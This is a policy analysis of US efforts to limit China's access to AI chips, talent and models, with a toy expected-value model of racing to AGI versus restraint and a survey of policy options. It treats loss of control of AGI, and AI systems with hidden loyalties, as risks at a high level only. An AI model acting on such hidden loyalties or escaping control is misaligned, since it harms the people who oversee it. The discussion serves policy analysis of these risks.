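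| Measure | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|
| Ban on some Chinese students, 2020 | Researchers trained in America take useful skills to China's arms industry |
| Company blacklists | The listed firms supply the PLA and can't easily buy through someone else |
| Chip export controls, from 2022 | The PLA uses American chips, or models that Chinese companies trained on them |
| Rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Chinese companies can't easily replace the chips they rent abroad |
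| Advisory on copying American models, September 2026 | Copying speeds up Chinese AI, and the PLA benefits |

Racing China to AGI makes an accident more likely, so it is worth doing only if a Chinese AGI would be much worse than an American one.

### Students and companies

The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) accuses Beijing of acquiring American technology partly to modernise the PLA. It took effect on 1 June 2020 and applies to Chinese students and researchers at graduate level or above. According to guidance from the University of Massachusetts (2020), they can't use student or exchange visas if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. BAL's *US proclamation issued to restrict entry of certain Chinese nationals* lists exemptions, including one for people in fields that officials think would not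 help fusion.

By the autumn of 2020 the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas, according to the law firm Law and Border. CSET estimated in 2021 that the ban could also keep out 3,000 to 5,000 new graduate students a year. These figures indicate the ban's reach but don't measure how much it has denied the PLA.

Law and Border calls the ban vague and too broad. The firm works for visa applicants, but its criticism has merit. The proclamation names no universities, and fusion involves so much of Chinese research that a student in almost any science could have some link to it. Most elite-university recruits to the state defence companies come from the Seven Sons, so a narrower ban on students from those universities and students with defence sponsorship would cover most of the known route into those companies and spare much harmless research. The present ban may sometimes help China.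 Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates in AI have mostly stayed to work in the United States, and a researcher who can't get in may join a Chinese laboratory instead.

Blacklists target organisations. The best known is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling American technology to anyone on it. One update added 140 names, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. But a listed organisation can often buy through someone else. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek rented time on Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, and that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory also got around the restrictions. Wrongly listed companies also lose customers and investors while they fight in court. In an earlier brief, CSET warned that even a limited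 crackdown on military suppliers could be counterproductive, and proposed better intelligence and controls based on the chips themselves.

### The argument over computing power

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, a change that CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls a landmark. Officials no longer had to work out which buyers had military ties, but the restriction also applied to hospitals and universities.

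CSET made a detailed case for such limits in April 2026, as Congress was considering new chip bills. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes two ways in which American computing power helps the PLA. The PLA seeks American chips for itself, and uses models that Chinese companies trained on American chips. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars from China, to model electromagnetic and infrared signals with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

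The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* reports that PLA bodies made 540 requests for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800. Costello, a former White House cyber official who studied the records for the data company WireScreen, found that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut the PLA off. Buyers used shell firms and other intermediaries, and in some records American chips were disguised as part of "domestic" servers.

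Nvidia replies that advanced AI systems use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the records show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling chips, but its point about training a frontier model is fair. The point is much less relevant to running a model, since sixteen H100s are more than enough to run the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that the PLA laboratory wanted. Export controls can't realistically keep such small numbers of chips out of China, but they might prevent a Chinese company from acquiring the tens of thousands it needs to match the best American models.

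McFaul and Bresnick's argument is therefore stronger for Chinese laboratories than for the PLA's own chips. If the PLA gets its best models from civilian companies, slowing those companies should slow the PLA, even if none of them cooperates with it. This benefit is limited because the PLA can also download American open-weight models, as it did with Llama. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the extent of the PLA's use of American chips can't be determined from public records.

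The chip export controls have had serious gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says the controls were based on an underestimate of how far companies could get by combining many weaker chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* judges that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. The US government has also loosened them. Since January 2026, it has reviewed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

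Critics of the controls argue that they push the PLA towards Chinese suppliers, which Washington can't cut off. CSET's evidence partly supports this, since many of the PLA's documents already require domestic technology and Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips. American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) rejects the argument, claiming that Beijing lets foreign firms in only until it has learned to replace them. If so, the PLA would have moved to domestic chips anyway.

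That is probably right about where the PLA was heading, but the controls still affect how fast it gets there. When Chinese laboratories can't buy from Nvidia, Huawei gets their orders and learns from their complaints. It can then sell better chips to both the laboratories and the PLA, which is what fusion is supposed to achieve. The controls therefore weaken China for some years but make its chip industry stronger later. That trade-off favors the controls if AGI arrives soon, but not if it takes twenty years.

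### Rented chips and copied models

Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting American chips in other countries. The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (roughly 760 H100s). Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

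The rule applies according to where a company has its headquarters, regardless of whether it works with the PLA. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media are exempt. A Chinese shopping site might therefore keep its rented chips while a Chinese drug developer lost them.

Early evidence suggests that the rule will hurt Chinese AI companies. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, could slip into 2027. But Zhipu has also released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its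 size, and a chip shortage gives companies a reason to seek such efficiency gains.

The rule also costs foreign businesses money. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. The firm thinks Chinese laboratories may now train their models at home and use foreign data centres only to run them. That could help Beijing in one respect. The Chinese state can requisition chips in China but not in Malaysia, so it could seize more of a laboratory's computing power if it ever decided to take the laboratory over.

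Chinese companies can also save computing power by "distillation", training a model on a stronger model's answers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and two others of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Such awareness would not show that the government directed the distillation. The agencies emphasise the harm to American technological leadership, so the advisory depends much less on the claim about fusion than the other measures do.

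The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Better safeguards seem to be having some effect, since one of The Business Times' sources partly blamed them for the delay to GLM-5.5. Altering answers is riskier than blocking accounts, because a university researcher who sends an unusual number of questions might get worse answers and never know. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

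### When racing would pay

The case for racing is that somebody will build AGI and it had better be the United States, while the case against is that people in a hurry make mistakes. A simple calculation, in which all the figures are invented, shows how the two weigh against each other.

Suppose an American-controlled AGI has a value of 1, loss of control a value of 0, and a Chinese-controlled AGI a value of *v*. Suppose too that racing raises the chance of an American lead from 70 to 85 percent but raises the risk of loss of control from 10 to 20 percent. If nobody loses control, the leading country gets AGI.

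- Racing is worth 0.80 × (0.85 + 0.15*v*) = 0.68 + 0.12*v*.
- Restraint is worth 0.90 × (0.70 + 0.30*v*) = 0.63 + 0.27*v*.

Racing is better if 0.05 is more than 0.15*v*, so *v* has to be below one third.

The claim about ruthlessness affects the calculation through *v*. Suppose a Chinese AGI would be worth 0.1 if the Party used it ruthlessly and 0.8 if it didn't. Someone who thought the two equally likely would put *v* at 0.45 and choose restraint. Racing would be the better choice only if the chance of ruthless use were more than two thirds, so thinking that the Party would probably be ruthless isn't enough to justify it.

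The answer is very sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change to one number | Racing is better if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.33 |
| Risk of loss of control with racing is 15%, not 20% | 0.65 |
| Risk of loss of control with racing is 25% | 0.05 |
| Risk of loss of control with restraint is 5%, not 10% | 0.09 |
| Risk of loss of control with restraint is 15% | 0.63 |
| Chance of an American lead with racing is 90%, not 85% | 0.47 |
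| Chance of an American lead with racing is 80% | 0.09 |
| Chance of an American lead with restraint is 60%, not 70% | 0.58 |
| Chance of an American lead with restraint is 80% | Racing is never better |

A change of five percentage points in either direction in the risk from racing moves the threshold almost to zero or to about two thirds, and nobody can estimate that risk that precisely. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for choosing a government's policy. The value of an American AGI is also disputable. Someone who puts it at 0.6, because a president might abuse it, should favor racing only if *v* is below 0.2. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be worse than loss of control should give *v* a negative value, which makes racing look much better.

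The calculation also treats the chance of winning and the risk of an accident as separate, but Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that they are connected. Leading in electricity or cars did not let anyone rule the world, and AI would be different only if it improved itself so fast that a small lead became overwhelming. Developers would then have almost no time to correct a faulty system, so racing would be most dangerous in the same situation where winning matters most.

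The same essay also predicts a high *v*, arguing, much as sceptics did in the forum debate, that a ruler whom nobody can overthrow has little need for camps. This is too hopeful, since the Party has also punished people who posed no threat to it.

The calculation ignores the possibility that several powers have AGI at once, which CNAS treats as one of four phases that policymakers should plan for. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the attacker could not test a perfect first strike in advance and the rival could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, *v* is higher for Americans than people who want to race usually assume. His argument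 is less reassuring for countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

China would also respond. If it sped up too, and racing therefore raised the chance of an American lead to only 75 percent, racing would be worth 0.60 + 0.20*v*, which is less than restraint whenever *v* is at least zero. A race could also cause a war. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a mistaken fear of losing could still lead to an attack.

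Suppose an agreement cut the risk of loss of control to 5 percent and left the chance of an American lead at 70 percent. Racing would then be better only if *v* were below 0.09. But if China cheated and the chance of an American lead fell to 60 percent, racing would be better whenever *v* was below 0.42. The case for an agreement therefore depends heavily on whether each government can check what the other is doing.

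### The main options and their advocates

**Outpacing China.** Aschenbrenner and many American officials want the United States to stay ahead because they fear what China would do with AGI. Sarah Kreps wants speed for a different reason. Kreps argues in the collection that the dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals have and may miscalculate, and that a fast and open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Brundage has the better argument, because Kreps's case depends on openness and a racing government has good reason to hide its progress.

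**Denying China inputs.** The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that innovating faster would not be enough, because China heavily subsidises its industries and steals technology. In 2025 Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, urged the government to strengthen its chip controls. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), bills in Congress would let lawmakers review chip licences and have the Commerce Department track chips after sale. But American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that such laws would probably limit American innovation too.

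The calculation shows why denial appeals to people who disagree about racing. If denial raised the chance of an American lead to 80 percent and left the risk of loss of control at 10 percent, it would be worth 0.72 + 0.18*v*. That beats restraint whenever a Chinese AGI would be even slightly worse than an American one. But denial might also change the risk of loss of control. A bigger lead gives American companies time to be careful but doesn't make them use it, and Chinese companies with fewer chips might cut safety tests before other work.

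Washington could also gather more information about China's advanced AI. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) believes that no Chinese company could refuse the Party, but Remler's six recommendations are mostly for producing and sharing information, such as publishing a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release and sharing findings with allies every month. These steps would cost little and be useful whatever the value of *v*.

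**Negotiating verified limits.** Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection that ordinary arms control fits AI badly because civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to see a country's commercial secrets as well as its military ones. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, perhaps through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of markets.

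China would be hard to bring into such a cartel because the 15th Five-Year Plan calls for common military and civilian standards, while the cartel would need separate ones. The proposal also does little about a civilian laboratory that loses control of its own model. The baseline safety standards with verification that Brundage supports would help more with that. So far, talks between Washington and Beijing have produced a channel for reporting incidents and some general promises, but no verifiable limits.

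One option is to strengthen checks on state use of AI in every country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to ensure that powerful AI systems obey the law rather than one leader, and to check these systems for hidden loyalties before using them. Amodei wants firm limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, including in democracies. In the calculation, making an American AGI 10 percent better would add 0.063 to the value of restraint, while racing could add only 0.05 even if a Chinese AGI were worth nothing.

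Outsiders can't impose such checks on Xi, so this option has the least effect in China, where power is most concentrated. It also protects a country's own citizens better than it protects foreigners, unless the rules cover what the government does abroad.
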